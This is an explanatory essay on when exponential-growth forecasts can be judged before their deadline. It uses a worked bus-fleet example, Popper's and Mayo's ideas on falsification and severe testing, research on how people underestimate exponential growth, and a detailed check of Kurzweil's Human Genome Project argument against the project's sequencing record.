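# When exponential-growth forecasts can be falsified before their deadline

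## What a growth forecast claims and what counts against it

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. Money at a fixed interest rate grows this way, and so do bacteria with plenty of food. Some technical quantities have grown exponentially for decades. The usual example is the number of transistors on a chip, and a more recent one is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. Forecasters like such trends because they seem to let them predict dates. If a quantity has doubled every year for a decade, a forecaster can extend the trend to predict when it will reach the level they associate with a driverless taxi or an AI system that does a month's work unsupervised.

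A quantity that keeps doubling stays small compared with its final value until shortly before it gets there. Some forecasters, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, conclude that slow early progress is no evidence against their forecasts. If slow progress never counted against such a forecast, no one could judge it before its deadline. Whether an earlier judgment is possible depends on what the forecaster claimed and on what it takes for an observation to count against a claim.

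### Level and rate

Suppose a city runs 10 electric buses in January 2027 and the number doubles every year. The January counts are then 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and, in 2034, 1,280. The doubling time, which is the time a growing quantity takes to double, is one year. In general, a quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time d reaches

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

after time t. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. That is why people plot such data on a logarithmic scale, an axis on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so that the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 640 to 1,280. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

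The level is how much has been reached so far, and the rate is how fast it is multiplying. In January 2030, three years into the seven-year programme, the city has 80 buses, about 6% of its target of 1,280. The programme is exactly on schedule, because it has made three of the seven doublings it needs, even though the level makes it look hopeless. If the buses had doubled only every eighteen months, the city would have 40, about 3% of the target. The difference between 3% and 6% is easy to overlook, but the slower growth would reach 1,280 in the middle of 2037, three and a half years late.

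Calculating a growth rate requires at least two counts and the time between them, because one count gives only a level. If a count grows from N₀ to N(t) in time t, its doubling time is t / log₂(N(t)/N₀). For example, going from 10 buses to 40 in three years means a doubling time of 3 / log₂ 4, or one and a half years. Small early counts are therefore useful for estimating the rate, though they reveal little as levels, provided they were made carefully.

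### What a complete forecast contains

People usually want a count so they can predict when something will happen, such as when the city will close its diesel depot. Suppose one forecaster says that the number of electric buses is growing exponentially and the depot will soon close, while another writes down everything in the right-hand column.

| Part of the forecast | Vague version | Complete version |
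|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | "electric buses" | electric buses in daily service, by the city's January count |
| Starting value | none | 10 in January 2027 |
| Rate | "exponentially" | doubling every year |
| Margin of error | none | 19 counts in 20 fall within a factor of 1.5 of the line |
| Threshold assumption | none | the depot closes once the count reaches 1,280, half the fleet |
| Deadline | "soon" | the end of 2034 |
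| Conditions | none | the national purchase subsidy continues |

Before the depot's fate is known, evidence can count against only the complete forecast. It implies about 80 buses in January 2030, with a margin from 53 to 120, so a count of 45 would be evidence against it. The same count would be consistent with the vague forecast, because the number of buses would have more than quadrupled and the period meant by "soon" would not have ended.

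In a master class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock observed that pundits leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood of their predictions, so nobody can assess their accuracy. He saw something rational in this vagueness, since the world keeps surprising people and pundits want to keep their followings. Forecasting tournaments prevent it by requiring explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods.

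Of the seven parts, the threshold assumption is the easiest to overlook. It is the claim that the forecast event happens when a measured quantity reaches a stated value, and the yearly bus counts do not test it. The city could reach 1,280 electric buses on time but keep the depot open as a reserve, in which case the forecast would be wrong about the event despite a perfect trend. The city could also close the depot before then to sell the land, so a forecast with a bad trend may still be right by luck.

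Forecasts about AI have this structure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon has doubled about every seven months, and extending the line gives week-long tasks by the late 2020s, assuming the trend continues unbroken. Saying what week-long tasks would bring about is a further claim, and the choice of event can matter more than the trend. The paper cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although many people would describe the two events in the same words.

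A forecast does not fully specify the quantity it predicts unless it names the version of the test used to measure it, because the test may change while the forecast is running. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of the time-horizon test run by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. For the seven systems with results on both versions, one doubling on the older version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the newer. A seven-month doubling time on the older version would therefore become just under six months on the newer, with no change in the AI systems themselves. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the comparison covers only seven systems and the plausible range for the 1.2 figure is 1.02 to 1.39.

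Costa also wants forecasters to state what they put on the horizontal axis, since some plot capability against calendar time and others against the computing power used in training. A forecast based on computing power needs systems with public figures for both capability and compute, but only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Outsiders therefore have very little data to check such a forecast against, however precise it is. The last item on Costa's list of minimum requirements for a defensible forecast is a testing procedure that the forecaster fixes in advance.

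The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave a good reason for stating a forecast's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he separated conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"), and held that natural science mostly deals in the conditional kind. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but a trend in human affairs depends on the circumstances that produced it and may reverse when they change. If the subsidy ends in 2028 and bus purchases collapse, the forecaster who named the subsidy as a condition has not been shown wrong, though the forecast is no longer much use.

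A condition added after a miss has to be judged differently from one stated in advance. Any prediction rests on several assumptions, so a forecaster can always blame a failure on an assumption other than the one being tested. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted conditions added this way when they led to new predictions that could fail. When astronomers found Uranus off its predicted path, they kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet had to be. Observers found Neptune there. In the bus case, a forecaster faced with a count of 45 might say that a strike at the factory delayed deliveries. That reply is reasonable if the order book shows about 35 finished buses waiting and the next count returns to the forecast line. Replying that "these things take time" leads to no such prediction,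 because it is compatible with any order book and any count.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos doubted that even the Neptune case was much of a test. If the observers had found nothing, he argued, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or the telescope and kept Newton's theory. He was surely right about well-established theories. A growth forecast has much less support than Newton's laws, which is a reason to protect it less from contrary evidence, but his point still means that a count that misses the forecast calls the rate, the margin and the conditions into question together.

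### Refutation, disconfirmation and severe testing

An observation refutes a claim if the claim rules it out, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". Deadlines matter for a reason that Popper (1959) explained with coin tosses in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. The statement that heads will always be followed immediately by tails is easy to refute, but no finite run of tosses can refute the statement that heads will be followed by tails at some time or other, since the tails may still come later. Similarly, "the depot will close one day" can never be refuted, but "the depot will close by the end of 2034" can be refuted on 1 January 2035 if the depot is still open.

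Refuting it any earlier is harder. Real forecasts come with a margin of error, so a count of 79 buses in January 2030 would not refute a forecast of 80. The margin makes the forecast a statement about probabilities, and Popper saw that such statements exclude no outcome. A fair coin can produce any finite run of heads, although in practice we will stop believing that a coin is fair if it comes up heads every time we toss it. Likewise, if the bus forecast is right and its errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the margin in the table, a count of 45 or fewer is still possible, with a chance of about 3 in 1,000.

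Even the outcome at the deadline doesn't settle whether a forecast was right if the forecast gave a probability. An extract published by Wharton describes a commentator who declared a forecast wrong because a law had been upheld. The forecast had given that outcome a 25% chance, and outcomes with a 25% chance are common.

Popper's solution was "practical falsification", in which scientists decide to treat highly improbable events as if they were ruled out. He admitted that logic does not settle how improbable an event must be, and in a later note he left much of that problem to mathematical statistics. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics whose work builds on Popper's, writes in *Severe Testing* (2025) that falsification is "nearly always statistical".

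Evidence against a growth forecast will usually disconfirm it, making it less probable without excluding it. The standard measure of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For example, a forecast might be that the number of buses doubles every year, and a rival hypothesis that it doubles every eighteen months, with the same margin of error. For January 2030, the forecast's bell curve is centred on 80 and the rival's on 40. A count of 45 would be about 40 times as probable under the slower growth. How confident anyone should be after seeing that count also depends on how plausible the two hypotheses were beforehand, which Bayes' theorem combines with the likelihood ratio.

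A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses chosen for it. In Mayo's example, a single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" infinitely strongly, but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, the bus count's ratio of forty to one in favour of eighteen-month doubling does not establish that doubling time, because the fleet may have jumped to 45 in one big purchase and then stopped growing.

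Mayo therefore adds a requirement she calls severity. Data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed with it less well if it were false.

If the test is whether the January count falls inside the forecaster's margin, slower growth that doubles every eighteen months would pass roughly 80% of the time in 2028, 39% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. In 2028 the margin runs from 13 to 30 buses, and the slower growth would give about 16. A count that matches the forecast in 2028 is therefore hardly worth reporting as a success, but a match in 2030 is strong evidence, at least against this rival. Growth rates closer to the forecast take longer to tell apart from it. None of these counts is a severe test against a rival that matches the forecast until 2032 and then flattens out, as S-shaped growth does.

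Mayo thinks it matters whether the forecaster named the test in advance, because someone who looks through many measures afterwards can probably find one that fits, whether or not the forecast is sound. A forecaster who got the number of buses wrong could turn to orders, charging points or passengers carried. Many Bayesians disagree because they hold that, once the data are in, all the evidence lies in the likelihoods, which don't depend on when the hypothesis was thought of. Bayesians can still value severity, however. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen and Sprenger (2023) argue that its value lies in specific, risky predictions, which raise the amount of evidence a test can be expected to deliver.

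Rubin (2025) argues that, even on Mayo's own terms, advance registration does not make severity easier to judge if researchers may then depart from their plan, because each departure raises the chance of error by an unknown amount. This concern applies to forecasts that run for years, since the city may well change how it counts buses in that time. It seems to be a reason to write a plan that covers foreseeable changes, and it does not excuse having no plan. Forecasters have many measures to choose from and a strong temptation to switch between them, so even someone who thinks the date on the document is irrelevant in principle has good reason to want the test named early.

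"Falsified early", then, has to mean "made much less probable by evidence named in advance". This definition keeps Popper's most useful requirement, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", but gives up on conclusive refutation. Sarma and colleagues propose much the same for policy, suggesting that governments tie any reassessment to observable indicators. One of their examples is AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, which would require revising the assumptions behind long timelines.

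The bus forecaster can do this by promising to give up the one-year doubling time if the January 2030 count is below 53 with the subsidy still in place. Anyone can calculate the error rates of this rule beforehand. If buses really are doubling every year, the forecaster has about a one in forty chance of abandoning a sound forecast. If they are doubling every eighteen months, the forecaster has about a nine in ten chance of catching the error, nearly five years before the deadline.

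## The argument that slow early progress proves nothing

A forecaster who names a test in advance has agreed to treat a low count as evidence against the forecast. Kurzweil, who has forecast exponential technological progress since the 1980s, thinks people are far too quick to treat low counts that way. One of his favourite examples is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA.

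According to Kurzweil (2007), scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1989, and mainstream researchers doubted that anyone could collect the rest in 15 years. Seven and a half years later the project had finished 1%, and the sceptics said they had been right. Kurzweil answers that "if you double one percent seven more times you get 100 percent", and says that this is what happened.

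Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, makes the same point with a parable. The owner of a lake wants to keep lily pads, which double every few days, from covering it and killing the fish. For months he sees only tiny patches. With less than 1% of the lake covered, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. He comes home a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128.

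Written out in full, the argument about the genome has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The amount of sequenced DNA has been growing exponentially.
2. At 1%, the project is about seven doublings away from the whole genome.
3. The amount will go on doubling at the same rate until the genome is complete.
4. Seven doublings at that rate fit into the seven and a half years that remain.
5. Therefore, the project will finish on time.

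If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Kurzweil also uses the story to reject the sceptics' inference from "1% at half time" to "the project will fail", and for that the premises need not be true. The inference is invalid if a project could be at 1% at half time and still finish on time. A project growing exponentially could do so, whether or not the real project was growing that way. To show that the project will succeed, however, he needs the premises to be true, and it is easy to slide from "this could still work" to "this is on course".

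### Why half time means 1%

Growing from one ten-thousandth to the whole is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes about 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000). Fifteen years is 180 months, so a project that grows steadily and finishes on time has to double its total every 13.5 months.

With steady growth, the first half of the project contributes the same factor as the second half, and since the two factors multiply to 10,000, each of them is 100. After seven and a half years the project has 100 × 1/10,000 of the genome, which is exactly 1%. In general, for a project of length T,

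N(T/2) = √(N(0) × N(T))

so the level at half time is the geometric mean of the starting level and the final level. The length of the project makes no difference. A thirty-year project that starts at one ten-thousandth, grows steadily and finishes on time also stands at 1% after half its time. Someone who expects progress along a straight line expects the ordinary average instead, which is about 50%.

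Kurzweil rounds his numbers a little. Getting from 1% to 100% takes 6.6 doublings, and a seventh would overshoot to 128%. He also reports doubling times of 11 to 13 months for processes of this kind, slightly shorter than the project needed. With a doubling time of 12 months, the project would have been 1.8% complete at the halfway point and finished after 13.3 years.

Kurzweil is right that extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a badly wrong forecast here. If the project grows at a constant exponential rate and reaches 1% halfway through its schedule, it adds about 0.46% of the genome in the year before that. At that pace, the remaining 99% would take 216 years. Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear" view and says it appeals to people because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight.

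Now suppose that the amount of sequenced DNA had doubled every 18 months.

| Years since the start | Doubling every 13.5 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2.5 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| 7.5 | 1% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 12.5 | 22% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 100% | 10% |

The slower project has sequenced a tenth of the genome by its deadline and finishes near year 20. Halfway to the deadline, on an ordinary chart 10 centimetres high, the faster project is 1 millimetre above the bottom and the slower one about a third of a millimetre, and most readers would think neither had made progress. On a logarithmic chart of the same height, running from 0.01% to 100%, they are at 5 and 3.8 centimetres, and the gap between them has widened steadily from the start.

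As in the bus example, anyone who knows the starting level can calculate the growth rates from the levels halfway to the deadline. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he writes that exponential growth surprises people "if one does not take care to follow its trajectory". The owner of the lake could have estimated the lily pads' growth rate by counting them on Monday and again on Friday.

### What a low level is evidence for

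A project that will succeed by steady doubling should be at a low level halfway to its deadline, but so should one that will finish five years late or one that has stopped growing. Suppose 19 in 20 measurements fall within a factor of two of the underlying trend, and an observer learns only that a project was measured at no more than 2% complete at half time. The chance of that report is about 98% if the project is on schedule and nearly 100% if it is late or stalled. The likelihood ratio is close to one, so an observer who thought success unlikely before the report should think it about as unlikely afterwards.

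The argument removes a bad reason to expect failure but gives no reason to expect success. Seven doublings would complete any project that is at 1%, including one that will never double again. The genome story is persuasive partly because Kurzweil told it after the project had finished.

The exact figure is much better evidence than the vague report, because it can be combined with the starting level to give an average growth rate. With the same margin of error, a measured level of 1% is about 180 times as probable if the amount has been doubling every 13.5 months as if it has been doubling every 18 months. On Kurzweil's figures, then, the 1% that the sceptics thought damning was strong evidence against an 18-month doubling time.

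Kurzweil does not always use these figures. A Fortune profile reports him saying that the project was 1% complete after seven years, which is close to the 2007 version. Kurzweil (2006) puts it at 2% after ten years, when a project growing at a constant exponential rate towards an on-time finish would have reached 4.6%. Reaching 2% in ten years means doubling every 15.7 months, a rate at which the project would have taken about 17.4 years. To finish on time, it had to speed up to a doubling every 10.6 months. In this version the sceptics had reason to doubt the deadline, since an observer who had measured the growth rate carefully would also have predicted a late finish.

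The choice of measure matters too. In the 2006 text, Kurzweil says that the amount of genomic data doubled every year, and that the cost of sequencing one base pair, a single "letter" of DNA, fell from $10 in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004. That is a 500-fold fall, or one halving about every 19 months. Both rates can be right, because data can grow faster than the cost falls if budgets also grow, but a forecaster who relied on cheaper sequencing alone would have expected slower growth. We need the actual sequencing record to decide which of these numbers to trust.

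The premise that seven doublings remain is unusually safe for the genome, because the genome has a fixed length and everyone can agree on what 100% means. It is much less safe elsewhere. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later, which Kurzweil attributes to the yearly doubling of computer power. Five doublings give 32 times the power, but nobody in 1992 knew how much power it would take to beat Kasparov. Even for the genome, a complete sequence was not the only goal. Kurzweil has written that completing it was "just the beginning of another even more daunting process", that of understanding the genome.

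The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, describes a forecast that failed even though the trend behind it continued. In the 1960s, *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would have freed Americans from working for a living, and that each would receive a middle-class income by post. Productivity kept rising exponentially, but people kept their jobs.

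### Sceptics who underestimate growth

Kurzweil says the sceptics make this mistake because most observers cannot think in exponential terms. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested something close to this in a classic 1975 experiment. They showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. Five steps further on, this series reaches 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the right answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

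Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) write in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that most people extrapolated as if the exponent were about a fifth of its real size, and did even worse from graphs. Using a fifth of the exponent would turn 22,026 into about 400, before any upward correction. They then gave 35 students series that shrank by a constant factor, and this time about a quarter of those who made predictions got them right.

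The psychologist Gregory Jones objected in *Perception of inflation* (1984) that nobody had told participants in the early experiments that the numbers would keep growing exponentially. Many curves pass close to 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, so no single continuation was correct, and Jones argued that people were extending a simpler curve, a quadratic. But people also underestimated growth when they were told it would continue. In a later experiment, Gideon Keren told Canadian participants that a price had been rising by 70% a year, was now $3, and would keep rising at the same rate for 13 years. The correct answer is $2,971, but the median guess was $20.70. Jones's quadratic gives $55.40, which is much closer to what people said. Keren replied that the underestimation was well documented and that only the mental process behind it was in doubt.

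In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and regrets that researchers increasingly cite it. Newer experiments still find that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked participants to estimate the spread of an infectious disease, where the correct answer was just under a million cases. Participants who learned that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, and 90% of them showed the bias. Among those who learned that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, the median was 256,000 and 67% showed the bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, 122 participants underestimated growth on ordinary charts but came close to the target on logarithmic ones.

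The bias is real, and Kurzweil may well be right that it affected the sceptics, but it is not evidence about the genome. The experimenters decided that their series would continue exponentially, so anyone who expected otherwise had to be wrong. With sequencing, whether the growth would continue exponentially was the point in dispute. People who underestimate growth will be sceptical both of trends that continue and of trends that are about to stop, so their scepticism is not evidence of either outcome. Discovering the bias is a reason to give their doubts less weight, but it adds nothing to the evidence for the trend.

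If people judge growth better from doubling times and logarithmic charts, as the experiments suggest, a forecaster who wants a forecast to be judged fairly should present the trend that way. The logarithmic chart will also make it easy to see when growth stops being exponential, because the line will no longer be straight.

### Trends, laws and successive technologies

The premise that the doubling will continue is the hardest one to defend. Popper attacked forecasts of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a 1957 book against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He objected that a trend is not a law. Farnam Street, a website about thinking and decisions, quotes his example of a law, which is that a thread of a certain make breaks under any weight above one pound. If someone hangs two pounds on such a thread, we can predict from the law that it will break.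 The law applies to every thread of that make, at any time.

The genome example has no equivalent of the law. The statement that sequencing doubled every 13.5 months describes one period, with the money, machines and laboratories of those years. The trend may end when those conditions do, as the growth in electric buses might end with the subsidy. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that forecasters seldom know all the conditions on which a trend depends. Because they cannot be sure that their list of conditions is complete, they cannot say how long the trend will last.

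Kurzweil has a better reply than his critics sometimes allow. He expects the exponential trend to outlast any one technology. As Lanier describes his view, the silicon chip is only one of five technologies that have kept computing on its exponential path since the first mechanical calculators, and something else will take over when chips reach their limits. In a question-and-answer text about his book, Kurzweil compares this with a gas, whose overall behaviour the laws of thermodynamics predict very reliably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He says that the price-performance of computing has followed its trend for over a century. He also points to his own forecasts. In the mid-1980s he saw that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was doubling every year from about 10,000 nodes, and he predicted a worldwide network for 1995 or 1996. By his account it arrived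 in 1993 or 1994.

A century of growth through several technologies is good evidence that growth in computing does not depend on any one of them. But it still depends on a successor arriving in time and improving at about the same rate, which has happened only a handful of times. A gas is more predictable because chance averages out over an enormous number of molecules. Even the gas laws have conditions, since a gas in a sealed container will not behave as predicted if someone opens it. The analogy also fits poorly with Kurzweil's best-known example, the Human Genome Project, because he says in the same text that predicting specific projects is not feasible. He could answer that sequencing as a whole was growing predictably and the project merely benefited, but then the project's deadline depended on more than the trend.

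Lanier doubts that the long curves are as solid as they look, because the person drawing one chooses the points. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier thinks neither this curve nor Kurzweil's supports a meaningful extrapolation. He also points out that real exponential processes run into limits. Dinosaurs probably grew larger at an accelerating pace while they competed on size, but they did not keep growing forever, and when they disappeared, other kinds of competition replaced the race for size.

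Popper's objection still allows forecasts to be tested, since he accepted conditional predictions. A forecaster can say that sequencing will double every 13.5 months while funding lasts, and others can check whether it does. Kurzweil's argument gives no reason to skip that check. His conclusion depends on the result, since seven doublings fit into seven and a half years only if the rate is high enough and stays high enough.

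Two counts are enough to calculate an average growth rate, but not to tell whether the rate has been constant. A project could start at 0.01% of its goal, double every nine months for five years, and then get stuck at 1%. Halfway to the deadline, at year 7.5, it would have the same 1% and the same average doubling time of 13.5 months as a project on schedule. Counts from earlier years would reveal the difference, because the project on schedule would have only 0.22% at year five, and the stuck project would show no growth between years six and seven. Real counts are noisy, so statistical methods are needed to tell a lasting change of rate from a poor year. But the relevant observations are all available by the halfway point, while the level is still 1%.

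## The Human Genome Project at its halfway point

The Human Genome Project published enough figures along the way for anyone to check Kurzweil's anecdote. It formally began in October 1990. In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the two US agencies behind it, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, planned for about 15 years of work at about $200 million a year, which put the halfway point in the spring of 1998.

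The human genome is roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, long. Laboratories called a stretch of sequence "finished" when it had fewer than one error in 10,000 bases and no gaps that existing methods could close. "Draft" sequence still had gaps and more errors. Finished sequence is the better measure for checking the anecdote because the project had promised to deliver it.

### How fast the finished sequence grew

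The sequencing researchers Lee Rowen, Gregory Mahairas and Leroy Hood put the finished share at about 2% in October 1997. A year later it was about 6%, or 180 million bases. The May 2000 figure comes from the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing*, and the late 2001 figure from Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*. The final figure covers the gene-containing part of the genome and comes from *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American effort. For comparison, the third column shows steady doubling every 13.5 months from 0.01% in October 1990.

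| Date | Finished | Steady doubling, on-time finish | Doubling time since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 2% | 0.7% | |
| October 1998 | 6% | 1.4% | 8 months |
| May 2000 | 20% | 3.7% | 11 months |
| November 2001 | 55% | 9% | 12 months |
| April 2003 | 99% | 22% | 20 months |

The growth was not smoothly exponential. If we treat May 2000 to April 2003 as one interval, the doubling times are roughly 8, 11 and 15 months, so the line on a logarithmic chart rises steeply at first and then less steeply. Yearly output rose throughout, from about 120 million bases in the year to October 1998 to more than 800 million a year at the end, but each year's output was a smaller multiple of the total already sequenced.

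Some of Kurzweil's accounts of the project fit this record better than others. If the total was already doubling about every eight months, it passed 1% in early 1997, which is close to his claim of 1% after about seven years. At the true halfway point, in spring 1998, it was between 2% and 6%. His 2006 account, with 2% after ten years, is badly wrong, since NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) reports that 24% was finished by June 2000. The project was well ahead of the steady curve he used to defend it.

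### What an observer could have checked in 1998

The low total in 1998 was part of the plan. *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins and Galas, set the goals for the five years to September 1998, and most of them concerned maps and technology. Sequencing machines read only a few hundred bases at a time, so laboratories cut the DNA into pieces and needed a map of landmarks to know where each piece belonged. The sequencing goal was only 80 million bases from all organisms together, including bacteria, yeast and worms, which is less than 3% of the length of one human genome.

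| | Goal | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map, for tracing inherited traits | 600 to 1,500 markers by 1995 | 3,000 markers, September 1994 |
| Physical map, for placing pieces of DNA | 30,000 landmarks by 1998 | 52,000, October 1998 |
| Sequence from all organisms | 80 million bases by 1998 | 291 million, including 180 million human |
| Sequencing capacity | 50 million bases a year by 1998 | 90 million |
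| Cost of a finished base | $0.50 by 1996 | about $0.50, October 1998 |

The mapping results, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* also records, were better than planned. The project had more than tripled its target for sequence, but that is weak evidence if the target was easy. Human Genome News' *NCHGR Sequencing Workshop Studies Goals, Technology, Training* (1993) reports that scientists at a workshop that April had recommended 275 million bases by 1998, a capacity of 100 million a year and a cost of $0.25 a base. The project narrowly met the recommendation for total sequence and fell a little short on capacity, and its cost per base was twice the recommended figure.

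The workshop also expected the project to miss an earlier goal of 10 million human bases by 1995. Missing it would not by itself have shown that the project would finish late, because the goal was higher than the final deadline required. On the steady curve in the first table, an on-time project would have had only about 6.5 million bases by then.

The growth rate was more informative than any of these goals. With 6% finished in October 1998, the project needed just over four more doublings. Finishing by the end of 2005 allowed 21 months for each, but that autumn the planners brought the deadline forward to the end of 2003, which allowed 15 months. The total had been doubling every eight months. Both percentages are rounded, but even if the true figures were 2.5% and 5.5%, the doubling time was under 11 months. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (Sanger Centre and Washington University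 Genome Sequencing Center, 1998) reported a similar pace. The two laboratories had finished 98 million bases, 60 million of them in the previous 12 months, so their total was doubling about every nine months.

An observer with these numbers had good reason to expect the project to finish on time. But extrapolating the eight-month doubling time would have predicted a complete genome in mid-2001, nearly two years too early.

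Sequencing capacity can be tied more closely to the deadline. In October 1998 about 2.8 billion bases remained, which was 31 years of work at 90 million a year. The planners wanted at least 500 million a year by 2003, but even if the laboratories had worked at that rate from the start, they would have finished only 2.6 billion bases by the end of 2003. To finish on time through steady growth, capacity had to double about every 15 months and pass 900 million a year in November 2002. NHGRI reported that it was over 1.4 billion by that month. The official target was too low to show whether the project would meet its deadline, so an observer would have had to calculate a better one.

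### Why sequencing sped up

People involved in the project have credited its acceleration to cheaper sequencing, a planned expansion, new machines and money, and competition from Celera Genomics, a company that set out in May 1998 to sequence the genome.

Between October 1998 and November 2002, sequencing capacity grew almost 16-fold, or four doublings, while the cost of a finished base fell from about 50 cents to under 9, or two and a half halvings. If the laboratories used all their capacity, their yearly spending on finished sequence rose from about $45 million to about $126 million. By this rough estimate, cheaper sequencing accounts for a little over 60% of the growth, measured in doublings, and bigger budgets for the rest. The split depends on the starting price. HUM-MOLGEN's *Human Genome Project Launches large-scale Effort to Sequence the Human Genome* (1999) gives an average of 20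 to 30 cents a base in March 1999, though that seems to include draft sequence. Starting from 25 cents would reduce cheaper sequencing's share to under 40%.

Cost was also the one measure on which the project was behind in 1998. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* acknowledges that costs had not fallen as fast as the two centres had predicted, because they could not expand production and cut costs as far as possible at the same time. The cost of sequencing a base halved about every 20 months from 1998 to 2002, close to the rate in Kurzweil's figures.

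The expansion began before Celera existed. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data sharing, leading sequencers called for pilot projects in human sequencing by 1995, and the winners of the resulting grants were known in January 1996. Finished sequence tripled between October 1997 and October 1998, the fastest growth in the table, and Celera can have influenced only the last few months of that period.

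In February 1999, when less than 15% of the genome had been sequenced in any form, the largest centres met in Houston to decide whether to speed up. Collins (2001), in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, recalls proposing a draft of 90% of the genome by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of the plan. The centres agreed to try, although some would have to increase production tenfold within months, and experience suggested that increases of more than two- or threefold in a year almost never worked. By September they had fallen well behind, partly because the new machines performed poorly at first. But the public databases held 1 billion bases in November and 2 billion in March 2000, so anyone who had treated the September shortfall as a lasting break in the trend would have been wrong within two months.

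Opinions differ on how much of this was due to competition. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* (Zerbino, Frankish and Flicek, 2020) describes a slow project that sped up when Celera made it uncertain whether the sequence would be publicly available. Russo, in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, reports that Robert Waterston, who ran the Washington University centre, gave two reasons, the new machines and Celera. Collins accepts that competition added an incentive but thinks the advances would have come anyway. He had led the American effort since 1993 and had an obvious interest in that answer, although the grants of 1996 support his view. Most plausibly, the pilot projects and new machines made a fast draft possible, and Celera helped determine how soon the centres attempted it.

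Celera's work is evidence that sequencing speed by then depended largely on resources. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) describes a factory with 300 sequencing machines that did its sequencing in nine months, though Celera also used the public data. An organisation with enough money could do in a few months what would have taken several years according to a trend based on time alone.

This looks more like a series of goals that people set, checked and mostly met than a law of doubling. The rate changed when funders awarded grants, laboratories installed machines or their directors changed priorities. In *The Human Genome Project*, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos credit explicit milestones tied to a timetable, and describe staff who tracked each centre's output from weekly reports and could reassign work if a centre fell behind.

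The sequencing goal in the 1993 plan assumed an exponential increase in capacity, but Collins and Galas attached conditions to it. They wanted $200 million a year for the whole project, adjusted for inflation, and an immediate $100 million a year for sequencing technology if the genome was to be complete by 2005. Funding was already short, at $171 million in 1993 against a projected need of $219 million. Popper accepted this kind of conditional forecast. It was reasonable to doubt the deadline because of the 1993 shortfall, and to doubt it less after the later grants.

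### Draft, finished and complete

How much of the genome the project had completed by June 2000 depends on what counts as complete. NHGRI reported that the project had 97% of the genome in overlapping fragments and had assembled the sequence of about 85%. About half of the genome was near-finished or better, and 24% was fully finished.

Growth rates also depend on the measure. The share of the genome sequenced to draft quality or better rose from under 15% in February 1999 to 85% in May 2000, doubling about every six months. Finished sequence doubled about every 11 months during roughly the same period, because the centres were putting most of their effort into the draft. Between May 2000 and November 2001, the finished share nearly tripled, while the share in draft or better rose only from 85% to 97%.

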